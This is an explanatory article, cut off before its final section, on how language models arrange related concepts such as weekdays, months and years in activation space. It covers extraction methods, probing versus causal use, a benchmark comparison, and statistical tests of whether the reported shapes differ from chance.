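# The geometry of concept families inside language models, and what it shows about their knowledge

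## Concept families and the argument from shape to knowledge

A concept family is a set of related concepts whose relations people already know, such as the days of the week, the months, the cities of a country, or the kinds of animal. A language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers can extract a vector for each member of a family and compare their positions.

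The best-known case is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the weekday vectors in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday, when viewed in the right plane. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found a similar loop in Llama 3.1 8B, which they report in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Nobody built a calendar into these models, which learned by predicting the next piece of text over an enormous amount of writing.

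A model whose representations of the weekdays form a ring may know how the week is organised and work out dates by moving round the ring, but concluding this from the shape requires several further claims. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) call the weekday ring the canonical example of such shapes and ask researchers to distinguish the observed geometry from the meaning and computation they infer from it.

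### Tokens, layers and activations

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each token a starting vector and passes it through a stack of layers; GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the information at each position separately.

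Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the layers communicate. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each part of each layer reads from it and adds its own result back. After three layers the vector at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

Here h₀ is the starting vector, and a and m are the contributions of attention and the perceptron in each layer. Whatever a layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer adds its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

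An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. We can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The individual entries have no privileged meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we rotated the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. A rotation changes the coordinates of each point but preserves the distances and angles between points, which is a good reason to study how the points lie relative to one another.

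### Concepts as directions

The idea that meaning has a geometry is older than the transformer. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple networks to predict words from their neighbours. This gave each word one fixed vector, called a static word embedding, learned entirely from co-occurrence statistics, which measure how often each pair of words appears close together. Arithmetic on these vectors gave meaningful results. The vector for King, minus Man, plus Woman, is nearest to Queen, and the step from France to Paris resembles the step from Germany to Berlin. On a test of almost 20,000 such analogies, one of their methods got 55% of the questions about meaning right and 59% of those about grammar. Only the exact expected word counted as correct, though the search excluded the words in the question.

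The same thought, carried over to large models, is the linear representation hypothesis. *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, a 2026 University of Chicago dissertation, describes it as an informal idea, that models encode high-level concepts as directions, which had lacked a rigorous formulation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, separate a strong version, on which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, on which this holds for some concepts only. On the strong version an activation h is roughly a weighted sum,

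h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction for one concept and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. To change the concept, one adds more of its direction.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, and a model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the usual explanation, models store many concepts in one activation as a sum of slightly overlapping vectors, and the interference stays tolerable because only a few concepts are present at a time. This makes the vector for April hard to isolate, because the activation at the word "April" also encodes the topic, the grammar, the tone and other information. One common tool for separating these parts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned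 dictionary. Engels and colleagues found their rings by grouping dictionary vectors that point in similar directions.

"Linear representation" also covers more than one claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) lists four. The displacement claim is that going from one concept to another adds about the same vector v each time. The decoding claim is that a weighted sum of an activation's entries, with weights w, recovers a property. The other two are the superposition claim above and the claim that a concept occupies a subspace, which may have more than one dimension. Both v and w are lists of d numbers, but they change differently when the space is transformed. If a matrix A stretches the space, v becomes Av, while w has to become the inverse transpose of A times w to give the same reading. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically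 evidence for another.

A ring is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a single line cannot hold a circle. Engels and colleagues therefore dropped the claim that every concept lies along a line. They kept the claim that activations are sums of a few concepts, but allowed each concept to occupy a plane or a slightly larger subspace. They count a representation as truly two-dimensional only if it cannot be broken into simpler pieces. Latitude and longitude, if they varied independently, would break into two separate lines, and dog breeds would break into alternatives that never occur together. They argue that the days of the week cannot be broken up in either way.

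### What a family adds

Suppose a researcher finds a direction along which activations shift when a model refuses a request, and pushing activations along it makes the model refuse more often. This is informative, but no outside fact determines what shape refusal should have in activation space. The direction gives one number per activation, and the researcher can only check whether that number is higher when the model refuses.

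The members of a concept family have known relations to one another, which can be compared with how the model arranges them. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) makes this exact by defining a feature as a set of values with a distance between every two of them. For the years of a century, the distance is the number of years between them. For dates, it is the shorter way round the calendar, and for a hierarchy such as the kinds of animal, it is a distance through a tree. In the model, each member is represented by its centroid, the average activation over many prompts that express that member. The distances and angles between the centroids make up the family's shape, and one can then compare the distances between centroids with the distances between the values they represent.

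Even a small family has many relations that its arrangement could get wrong. Seven weekdays have 21 pairwise distances, and a hundred years have 4,950. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring starting point and direction, and only one matches the calendar. Modell and colleagues checked the order of GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999. They ranked the activations by their distance along the curve from the average for 1900, then compared that ranking with the true order. The rank correlation was above 0.99, where 1 would be perfect order.

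A concept family can also reveal relations that a search for one direction per relation would miss. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) argues that models encode relations in the arrangement of their vectors rather than in a specific direction for each relation, so two concepts far apart in the space can still be closely related in a particular context.

The comparison depends on which dimensions are plotted. Engels and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of points varies most. The ring was usually clearest in the plane of the second and third components. The first component tracked intensity, so they suggest that the whole structure is more like a cone. Modell and colleagues plotted the Mistral weekdays and months in three dimensions and found loops that also bend along the third dimension and are much less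 circular than they look in two.

### Present, decodable, used

Philosophers of mind call a match like this a structural correspondence, meaning that the relations among some internal states preserve the pattern of relations among some things outside. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) warns that such correspondences are easy to find. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and there may well be some way to pair a person's neurons with objects around them so that the differences in hue match a relation among the objects. It would be odd to say that the hues represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to hue. On most accounts, a structural correspondence counts as representation only if the system also exploits it.

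It therefore helps to distinguish three terms. Information is present in an activation if the activation varies with it. It is decodable if a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from activations, can recover it. It is used if later layers compute with it and the model's output depends on it. Decodable information that has no causal role in the task at hand is inert.

A probe's result is an imperfect guide to what an activation encodes. A weak probe may miss information that the activation holds in a tangled form, while a powerful one may compute the answer itself. If an activation holds both "Monday" and "two days later", a powerful enough probe can output "Wednesday" whether or not the model ever computes it. Barez and colleagues distinguish between properties that can be computed from a representation and properties encoded in it, and they recommend simple probes for that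 reason.

The difference between information that can be decoded and information the model uses matters more for the argument here. An activation can retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and probes can't distinguish this from information that is used. Researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. They can do this by patching, which replaces all or part of the activation with one from another prompt, or by steering, which deliberately alters it during a run. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used patching on transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes decoded the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

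*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a related split by ranking the same SAE features by how heavily a probe relied on them and by how much a small change to them moved the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the model's choice, while a smaller set influenced both the probe and the choice. If a researcher erases some information and the output stays the same, the model may still use that information, because it may have had another copy, as Barez and colleagues note.

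### The argument in seven premises

Suppose the weekday vectors form a ring. To conclude that the model knows the order of the week and computes with it, and then to generalize this into a way of reading a model's knowledge, we need roughly the following argument.

1. The extracted vectors carry the concept and not accidents of the prompts. If every Monday sentence were about work and every Saturday sentence about leisure, the centroids would differ, but partly because of work and leisure.

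2. Their arrangement differs from chance. Coincidence is the first rival explanation that Williams raises. A handful of points in thousands of dimensions allows a great many flat views, and a researcher free to choose among them may find one that looks orderly.

3. The arrangement reflects knowledge of the domain and not only which words appear together. Words for similar colours may occur in similar sentences, in which case vectors that merely track word use would also match the colours. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone writes about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland and right about what people write.

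4. Later layers use the arrangement to produce answers. Williams divides this into two questions: whether the model's processing is sensitive to the relations between the vectors, and whether its success depends on how closely those relations match the real ones. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their rings for calendar arithmetic. Wurgaft and colleagues, two years later, still wrote that the field had barely begun to understand what causal role such structures play.

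5. Positions between members stand for intermediate values. Researchers often fit a manifold, here a smooth curve, through the seven weekday centroids. The curve passes through places where no centroid lies, and a point halfway from Monday to Tuesday might stand for late Monday night, for doubt between the two days, or for nothing. Gupta and colleagues call the belief that every point has a meaning the continuous manifold assumption.

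6. The shape holds across contexts. A ring that appears only in answers to arithmetic questions may belong to the question format. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can identify again in different contexts, so a shape that changes with every prompt would be a poor candidate for the model's knowledge of the week.

7. Such shapes cover enough of what the model knows. Days and months are a tiny and unusually tidy part of it. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of SAE features in GPT-2 and said it was unclear why they had not found more interpretable shapes. Perhaps they failed to recognise some, or their method was too weak, or most such shapes have more than two dimensions, or there are few to find. The models in these studies are also far smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026.

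The premises depend on one another less than their numbering suggests. A model could calculate with a ring learned entirely from word statistics, so using a shape does not require that the shape come from anything richer than text. A model could also do calendar arithmetic perfectly well with seven separate positions for the days and nothing meaningful between them. And a shape might hold in every context without any later layer using it.

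If all seven held, researchers could read much of a model's knowledge without asking it questions. They would extract the concept families in a domain and compare each family's shape with the facts. If the model's internal map placed a city too far east, they could predict wrong answers about distances and time zones, even for questions the model had not yet been asked, and moving the city's vector should correct those answers. They could also detect when a model's answers differed from what it represented internally.

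The first two premises alone show only that the activations contain a real regularity, tied to the concept and unlikely to be an accident. This is still useful, because it describes how the model arranges its vectors and gives any theory of training something to explain. But the map might reflect how people write about cities, and the later layers might never use it. If so, we would have no reason to expect the model to give a wrong answer about a city that is misplaced on the map.

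## How the shape of a family is extracted from activations

A researcher can extract a ring of weekdays from a language model's activations by writing prompts that mention each day, recording an activation from each prompt, averaging the activations for each day and plotting the averages. Each step involves choices, several of which can change the resulting shape.

### From prompts to seven points

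The first step is to write the prompts. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 sentence templates and put all seven days into each, which makes 140 prompts such as "On Monday, she missed her train". An informal blog post, *The Geometry of Concept Families in Language Model Residual Streams*, used contrastive extraction, with sentence pairs written by a language model. Each day has about 20 pairs, with one sentence that includes the day and one that doesn't, such as "The meeting is scheduled for Monday" and "The meeting is scheduled". The vector for Monday is the average difference in activations between the two sentences in each pair.

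The researcher then chooses a layer and a token position. The obvious position is the weekday itself, where Gupta and colleagues could recover the day from the earliest layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At the tokens after it, the ring shrank to about a tenth of its radius. Another option is the position where the model is about to answer a question such as "What day is two days after Monday?" There they recovered the day only 12% of the time at layer 2, worse than guessing, and did not pass 80% until layer 18. Chat models also wrap the user's text in extra tokens that mark whose turn it is. The number of these tokens varies between models, which can shift the best position for extraction, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026).

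Averaging is supposed to remove everything in the prompts except the day. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes down the assumption that makes this work:

x = φ(z) + η(ξ)

Here x is the activation, z is the member (Monday, say) and ξ is everything else about the text. The activation is a sum of one part that depends only on the member and one that depends only on the rest. If the rest of the text is also statistically independent of the member, then averaging over many prompts for the same member gives

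c(z) = φ(z) + η̄

where η̄, the average of the second part, is the same for every member. It drops out when we subtract one centroid from another, so the differences between centroids are the differences between the members' own vectors.

The researcher also has to decide what the prompts for one member have in common. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped their arithmetic questions by the correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the Wednesday centroid, and most of the prompts for that centroid name a different day. Their ring, read at layer 28 of 32, therefore shows how the answers are arranged, while the ring from Gupta and colleagues' template sentences shows how the days mentioned are arranged.

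Most procedures then subtract a baseline. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used the prompt "Tell me about {word}" for 50 words, read the activation just before the model's reply, and subtracted the average over other words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used the same prompt but took its baseline from 100 unrelated nouns. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the distances within a family if we subtract the same vector b from every centroid, because (cᵢ − b) − (cⱼ − b) = cᵢ − cⱼ. It does affect cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin, because subtracting b moves the origin. Cosine similarities from two studies with different baselines are therefore not comparable.

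Separate baselines for each member are riskier. In the blog post's design, Monday and Saturday each have their own control sentences, so any difference between the two sets of controls affects the measured distance between the days. Rescaling can also change the family's shape. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* built each vector from 72 contrastive prompts, averaging over all the tokens, then scaled it to length one, which discards any difference in length between members.

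The last step is PCA. Seven centred centroids span at most six dimensions, and PCA reduces these to two or three. The result depends on whether PCA is run on the centroids or on the individual activations. Gupta and colleagues ran it on individual activations from sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different clock hours. The first component captured 19.5% of the variance, nearly all of it due to clock time. The weekday ring lay in the second and third components, which together held a quarter of the variance, so a plot of only the first two components would not have shown the ring. Averaging each day's activations over the hours first would have removed most of the variation due to clock time, since every day appeared with the same hours.

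### Why no single vector turns each day into the next

Suppose that the seven centroids form a perfect ring with centre m and radius r. If we number the days from 0 to 6, the position of day k is

c(k) = m + r·cos(kθ)·e₁ + r·sin(kθ)·e₂, with θ = 360°/7 ≈ 51.4°

where e₁ and e₂ are two perpendicular directions of length one. Neighbouring days are then 0.87 radii apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues measured 0.90 on sentences from the web, and in their clock-time prompts the angle between neighbours ranged from 44.5° to 59.6°, so the real ring is somewhat uneven.

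No single vector can move every day of the week to the next, the way one vector moves a country to its capital in static word embeddings. If the same vector s did this for every day, then c(k+1) = c(k) + s. Seven steps from Monday lead back to Monday, so c(0) = c(0) + 7s. Then s would have to be zero, and all seven days would be at the same point. The argument works for any closed loop, round or not. On the perfect ring, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday differ in direction by 154°, so they are almost opposite.

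A rotation about the centre does what the added vector can't:

c(k+1) − m = R·(c(k) − m)

where R turns the plane by 51.4°. How far and in which direction a point moves now depends on where it starts, and seven turns make a full circle. If the loop is an ellipse, the map has to stretch and squash as well as turn.

The blog post's author tried this on a model the post calls "Qwen3-13B" and describes as having 40 layers. The author fitted R to the six steps from Monday to Sunday, then separated the rotation from the stretching. The angle settled near 51° from about layer 10 onwards. R stretched the least around layer 22. In earlier and later layers, the days looked more like a spiral, with the widest gap between Sunday and Monday. The fitted angle for the months never quite settled at the expected 30°. The four compass points formed a square at some layers and a trapezoid at others, with north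 and south closer together. The author attributes this closeness to how often the two words occur together.

This illustrates well how much a shape can vary by layer, but it is weak evidence about the model. When seven points go once round a centre in order, the steps average 360°/7, or about 51°, however unevenly the points are spaced. An angle near 51° therefore shows little more than that the days are in order. The fit also leaves out the step from Sunday to Monday, which would close the loop.

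### Directions, subspaces and curves

Unlike PCA on raw activations, supervised methods use labels that show which prompt belongs to which member of the family. The simplest is difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of prompts without the concept from the average of prompts with it. This gives a single direction, which may separate sentences about animals from other sentences but does not capture the difference between a lion and a frog. For a whole family, researchers can compute the centroid, or average activation, of each member, take the differences between all pairs of centroids (21 pairs for the weekdays), and keep the main directions among them.

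A linear probe learns a set of weights for each member of a family, so that the weighted sum of an activation's entries is highest for the correct member. The weight vectors also span a subspace, though not necessarily the same one.

A linear subspace passes through the origin of activation space, and there is no reason to expect the weekday activations to be anywhere near the origin. An affine subspace adds an offset:

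{ L·q + b }

The columns of L are the k directions of the subspace, q holds the k coordinates of a point within it, and b is the offset, usually the average activation for the whole family. For the weekdays, b moves the plane to where the ring is, and L sets the plane's tilt.

Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the activations to 64 dimensions and then passed a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through their centroids. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) notes that such a curve requires labels for the members, an order to join them in, and a decision on whether the ends meet, all set beforehand. A closed spline through the weekdays is a loop because the researcher chose to close it, and the same procedure would draw a loop through seven random points. Gupta and colleagues therefore checked the order separately by looking for the shortest closed route through the seven centroids.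 This route followed calendar order for every curve they fitted.

### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe also fits a curve or surface, but it doesn't need centroids, and it learns which functions of the concept the activations encode. It starts from the superposition equation and writes the member's part as a sum:

φ(z) = f₁(z)·u₁ + f₂(z)·u₂ + …

Each f is a function of the concept's value, and each u is a direction in activation space. A perfect weekday ring would have two terms. Their functions would be the cosine and sine of the day's angle, and u₁ and u₂ would span the plane of the ring.

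The first stage finds the functions. An ordinary probe for release dates fixes its target, the year, and learns weights w and a constant b that predict it from the activation. The Manifold Probe learns the target as well, by minimising

Σ ( f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b )² + λ₁·‖w‖² + λ₂·∫ f″(z)² dz

over f, w and b together. The first term asks for a function that a weighted sum of the activation can predict. The other two penalise large weights and wiggly functions. Since f = 0 would be trivially easy to predict, the method requires f to have mean zero and variance one. It then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, a third uncorrelated with both, and so on.

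The second stage finds the directions by regressing the activations on fₖ, which is now known. The resulting uₖ is the change in the activation when fₖ rises by one, whereas w is used to compute fₖ from an activation. Modell proves that the two stages recover φ exactly, given unlimited data, when the superposition equation and the independence assumption hold.

He applied it to Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States, using half of each set for fitting and half for testing. The most predictable function of time was nearly the year itself, which earlier probes had already found. Several other functions were also predictable, and after a rotation to make them easier to interpret, the top five roughly separated the decades. On unseen works, the activations explained between 34% and 44% of the variance in these functions.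 For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and after the same rotation, many of the top 32 picked out single states. A flat map would need only two functions, whereas the model's map of the country is a sheet that bends through many dimensions. A probe for latitude and longitude alone would miss most of this structure. Adding points on the fitted time curve to activations also shifted the release years that the model gave.

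Modell estimates that the method might need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, and suggests reducing the dimensions with PCA when there are fewer. The dataset also has to satisfy the method's independence assumption. If most of the older works were books and most of the newer ones songs, the curve for time would partly reflect the type of work.

### Comparing the methods on one benchmark

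In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared how well ten methods recover a family, using six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four models. For each member, they had GPT-5 write 100 sentences ending in that member's name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". They cut off the last word and recorded the activation at the point where the model has to predict it. They repeated the fitting on different subsets of each family, leaving out some members or a whole category such as reptiles.

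The test is to draw random points from whatever the method recovered and see what the model writes under their influence. For a sampled point s and the model's own activation h, the intervention is

h′ = (1 − α)·h + α·s

where α sets the strength. The model meanwhile answers an unrelated instruction, such as whether the five-second rule is real. Five instructions with 30 points each give 150 outputs, and another language model scores them.

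A good representation of animals should be exclusive, so that every point in it produces animals, and complete, so that the points between them produce many kinds. The concept score, from 0 to 2, measures exclusivity. An output gets 2 if it clearly mentions an animal and 1 if the word appears in another sense, such as a Jaguar that someone drives. The diversity score measures completeness through entropy. If p is the share of mentions that go to each member, then

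D = −Σ p·log p / log Z

where Z is the number of possible members, or the number of outputs when nobody can list them all. D is 0 if every output mentions Monday and 1 if the seven days come up equally often. The benchmark adds the same measure for categories such as birds and fish, which gives a total out of 2, and doubles D for days and years, which have no categories. Two more scores cover fluency and whether the output still follows the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of all four, so one very low score drags the total down.

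These are the averages over the concepts, out of 2. The spline is missing because it needs an ordered family, and the last row is a control.

| Method | What it recovers | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing (asks for the topic in words) | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Difference of means, all pairs | Affine subspace | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
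| Factor analysis | Affine subspace | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| PCA | Affine subspace | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Low-rank linear probe | Affine subspace | 1.56 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| Linear probe | Affine subspace | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | One cloud out of 9,000 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| SAE | Several directions | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Difference of means, single | One direction | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
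| ReFT-r1 | One trained direction | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Random points around the family's mean | Offset only | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The affine subspaces beat the single directions in every model, and the differences among the five subspaces were far smaller than the spread between concepts and subsets. The number of dimensions, from 1 to 16, also made little difference. The offset b mattered a great deal, since scores fell in all four models when Appapogu and colleagues set it to zero and kept the same directions. In Gemma-3-1B, points scattered at random around the family's mean, without the directions, still scored 1.39 and produced as wide a range of members as the best subspace, with a diversity score of 1.53 for both. The same control scored far lower in the three larger models, so the directions matter there as well.

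This result is slightly awkward for the study of shapes, because the offset is what all the members have in common, and the shape consists of the differences between them. The part of the representation that contributed most to the score therefore contains no information about the shape. The score also doesn't measure the relations between members. A method that swapped Tuesday and Friday could score just as well, because the judge counts which days appear, not where they came from. MAxBench is useful for testing whether a method has found the region that contains a family, but a high score doesn't mean that the arrangement inside that region is correct.

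The benchmark reports results for the spline only on the days family. In Gemma-3-27B, the spline scored 1.93, higher than every other method, including prompting at 1.87. In Qwen-3.5-4B, it scored 1.73, level with the affine subspaces and below prompting at 1.80. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.71, lower than all five affine methods. Leaving some days out of the fit lowered the spline's score in all three models.

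Apart from that one win for the spline, asking for the topic in a prompt worked best in the three larger models. Gemma-3-1B, which is bad at following such requests, was the only model where most of the methods beat prompting. No method consistently outperformed prompting, so a prompt is enough for someone who just wants a model to talk about animals. But prompting doesn't produce a shape to examine, so it can't replace the other methods here.

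The methods also seem to find members of a family that they weren't given. In Gemma-3-1B, factor analysis produced an average of 72 mentions of animals that were not in its training list. But in Gemma-3-27B, and with some methods in Qwen-3.5-4B, some real concept families scored lower than a control set of unrelated nouns such as "door" and "king". Either these families don't have the geometry that the methods assume, or the methods fail to find it.

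### Telling the concept from its prompts

The superposition equation also shows how the first premise, that the vectors carry the concept and not accidents of the prompts, can fail. If the rest of the text depends on the member, the centroid becomes

c(z) = φ(z) + η̄(z)

and the second term no longer cancels. More prompts of the same kind won't help, because they only estimate the wrong average more precisely.

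The best remedy is to put every member into the same text. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and made seven versions of each, one for every day. In the original excerpts, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the distance between neighbouring days, and the ring was hard to make out. Subtracting from each activation the average over the seven versions of its excerpt reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and revealed seven clear clusters. Most of the scatter had come from the context shifting all seven days together, as the equation assumes, which supports the first premise for weekdays in this model.

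The format of a prompt can still affect the results when every member of a family is placed in the same text. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Vectors extracted from multiple-choice questions also raised the probability of an opening bracket, and those extracted from French prompts pushed the model towards French answers. If all the prompts for a family share one format, its effect may cancel out between members, but a researcher can't confirm this using only that format.

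Extracting the family again with different templates can show whether the vectors reflect the concepts or the wording of the prompts. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, describes a test of this kind. It compares the vectors for one concept across several templates with the vectors for different concepts within one template. If the vectors reflect the concept, those in the first group should be much more similar to each other than those in the second. For a family, one would also compare the shapes, for instance by checking whether the 21 distances between the days of the week rank in the same order with both sets of prompts.

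Another check is to steer the model with the extracted vector and see whether the concept turns up in its output, as *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* did for every vector. This can show that a vector for Monday carries Monday but can't rule out other content, since a vector that combined Monday with office work might pass just as easily. The same study also kept temperatures written in figures out of its sentences about ice and steam, because a shared word could have created the match between the two families it compared.

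Weekdays are an easy case because almost any sentence about one day makes sense with another. Countries and animals are harder. The MAxBench sentences for Egypt, which GPT-5 wrote, describe Egypt, so its centroid averages over pyramids and whatever else the sentences mention. Replacing Egypt with Peru would make the sentences false. A neutral template such as "Tell me about {word}" avoids this but relies on a single format. The pyramids also may not be an accident of the prompts, since knowing about them may be part of having the concept of Egypt.

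## Which reported shapes differ from chance

Testing the second premise, that a family's arrangement differs from chance, requires working out how likely each shape is to arise by chance. Twelve months placed at random would almost never fall into calendar order around a loop, but the vectors for four kinds of animal form a tetrahedron almost wherever they lie.

### The reported shapes

Engels and colleagues found the rings for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Modell and colleagues traced a curve for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, and Modell fitted a curve to release dates in Llama 2-7b. The online notes *feature manifolds* also describe a two-dimensional surface for colour names, from Modell and colleagues. Other researchers have reported flat maps of places and a helix for numbers.

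*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) reports that language models represent the night sky as a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich studied seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They wrote 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and filled in the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In all but one of the models, they could read an object's position on the celestial sphere from a few principal components.

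The shapes reported for categories, such as the kinds of animal, are polytopes, trees and lattices. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes polytopes, solids with flat faces and one corner per member, in Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports a simplex, the simplest kind of polytope, for the Germanic languages. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that the principal components of Gemma 2B's word vectors separate the largest branches of a concept tree first and the smallest last. They attribute this pattern to word statistics.

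A lattice is an order in which any two concepts have a closest shared superconcept (their join) and a broadest shared subconcept (their meet). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this structure in Llama-3 models. Its method represents each concept by how strongly that concept projects onto a set of attribute directions. The computed join of "sparrow" and "robin" was near "avian", and that of "dog" and "wolf" was near "predator".

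### How often chance gives the right order

There are (n − 1)!/2 ways to order n points around a loop, ignoring starting point and direction. If all are equally likely, the chance of the correct order is 2/(n − 1)!.

| Family | Members | Possible orders | Chance of the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass points | 4 | 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Days of the week | 7 | 360 | 1 in 360 |
| Months | 12 | 19,958,400 | About 1 in 20 million |

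A square of compass points in the right order is very weak evidence. Weekdays in the right order are good evidence if the researcher chose the layer and the plane beforehand. Seven centroids have up to six principal components, which pair up into 15 planes, so a model with 32 layers gives 480 possible plots. If the plots were independent, about 1.3 of them would show calendar order by chance. That figure is rough because neighbouring layers are far from independent, but a researcher who browses the plots and publishes the best one can't claim that the probability of getting calendar order by chance was 1 in 360.

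Searching through many plots is unlikely to explain the order found for the months. Their 11 components give 55 planes per layer, or 1,760 plots over 32 layers. If the months were placed at random, the chance that even one plot would show the right order is about 1 in 11,000. For the weekdays, Gupta and colleagues checked the order along the shortest closed route through the centroids, which avoided choosing a plot by eye. The ring also appears in several models, which random placement would not explain.

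The calculation assumes that a model without knowledge of the order would arrange the days completely at random. But such a model might place Saturday next to Sunday, because people write about both as the weekend, and arrange only the other days at random. Of the 360 possible orders, 120 keep the weekend together, so the chance of the calendar order rises from 1 in 360 to 1 in 120.

### How PCA draws waves and loops

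An open sequence can also pass the ordering test. If the weekdays lay along a horseshoe from Monday to Sunday, the shortest closed route through them would follow the horseshoe and then cross the gap from Sunday back to Monday. The route would match the calendar order even though the days don't form a ring.

PCA tends to produce such horseshoes. Suppose only that two members of a sequence are more similar the fewer steps there are between them, and that the similarity falls off smoothly. This nearly determines the principal components. On the k-th component, the coordinate of member i out of n is close to a multiple of

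cos(kπ(i − ½)/n)

The first component traces half a wave over the sequence, the second a full wave, and the third a wave and a half. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, which looks like an arch. Plotting the second against the third gives a loop whose two ends cross.

A random walk also has these components. If a point starts at a random place in a space of thousands of dimensions and takes 100 steps, each in a random direction, its positions follow the cosine waves above. The k-th component holds about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A plot of the first two, which together hold three quarters of the variance, shows a clean arch with the points in nearly perfect order along it. The curve for the years in GPT-2 therefore shows that each year lies near the years just before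 and after it, which would not happen with shuffled labels, but the bend and the waves need no further explanation.

For a family that really is cyclic, similarity depends on the shorter way round, and the first two waves are

cos(2πi/n) and sin(2πi/n)

which trace a circle. The way to distinguish this from an open sequence is to check whether the loop closes, so that Sunday is about as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. The ring that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B closes in this way, whereas the spiral in some layers of the blog post's Qwen model looks more like an arch.

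Engels and colleagues saw their rings most clearly in the second and third components, where an open sequence also appears as a false loop. In that false loop, the ends of the sequence cross, so Monday and Sunday swap places and the days are out of calendar order. Finding the days in calendar order in that plane is therefore evidence that the ring is not this artefact.

Nava and Wyart proved a similar result for trees. If the similarity between two concepts depends only on the number of steps between them in a symmetrical binary tree, and falls as that number grows, the leading component has the same sign throughout the tree. Later components separate the largest branches, such as plants and animals, before smaller ones, such as birds and fish. A plot with animals and plants on opposite sides therefore confirms that concepts close together in the tree have similar vectors, but it doesn't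 require a special mechanism for hierarchy.

### Categories as polytopes

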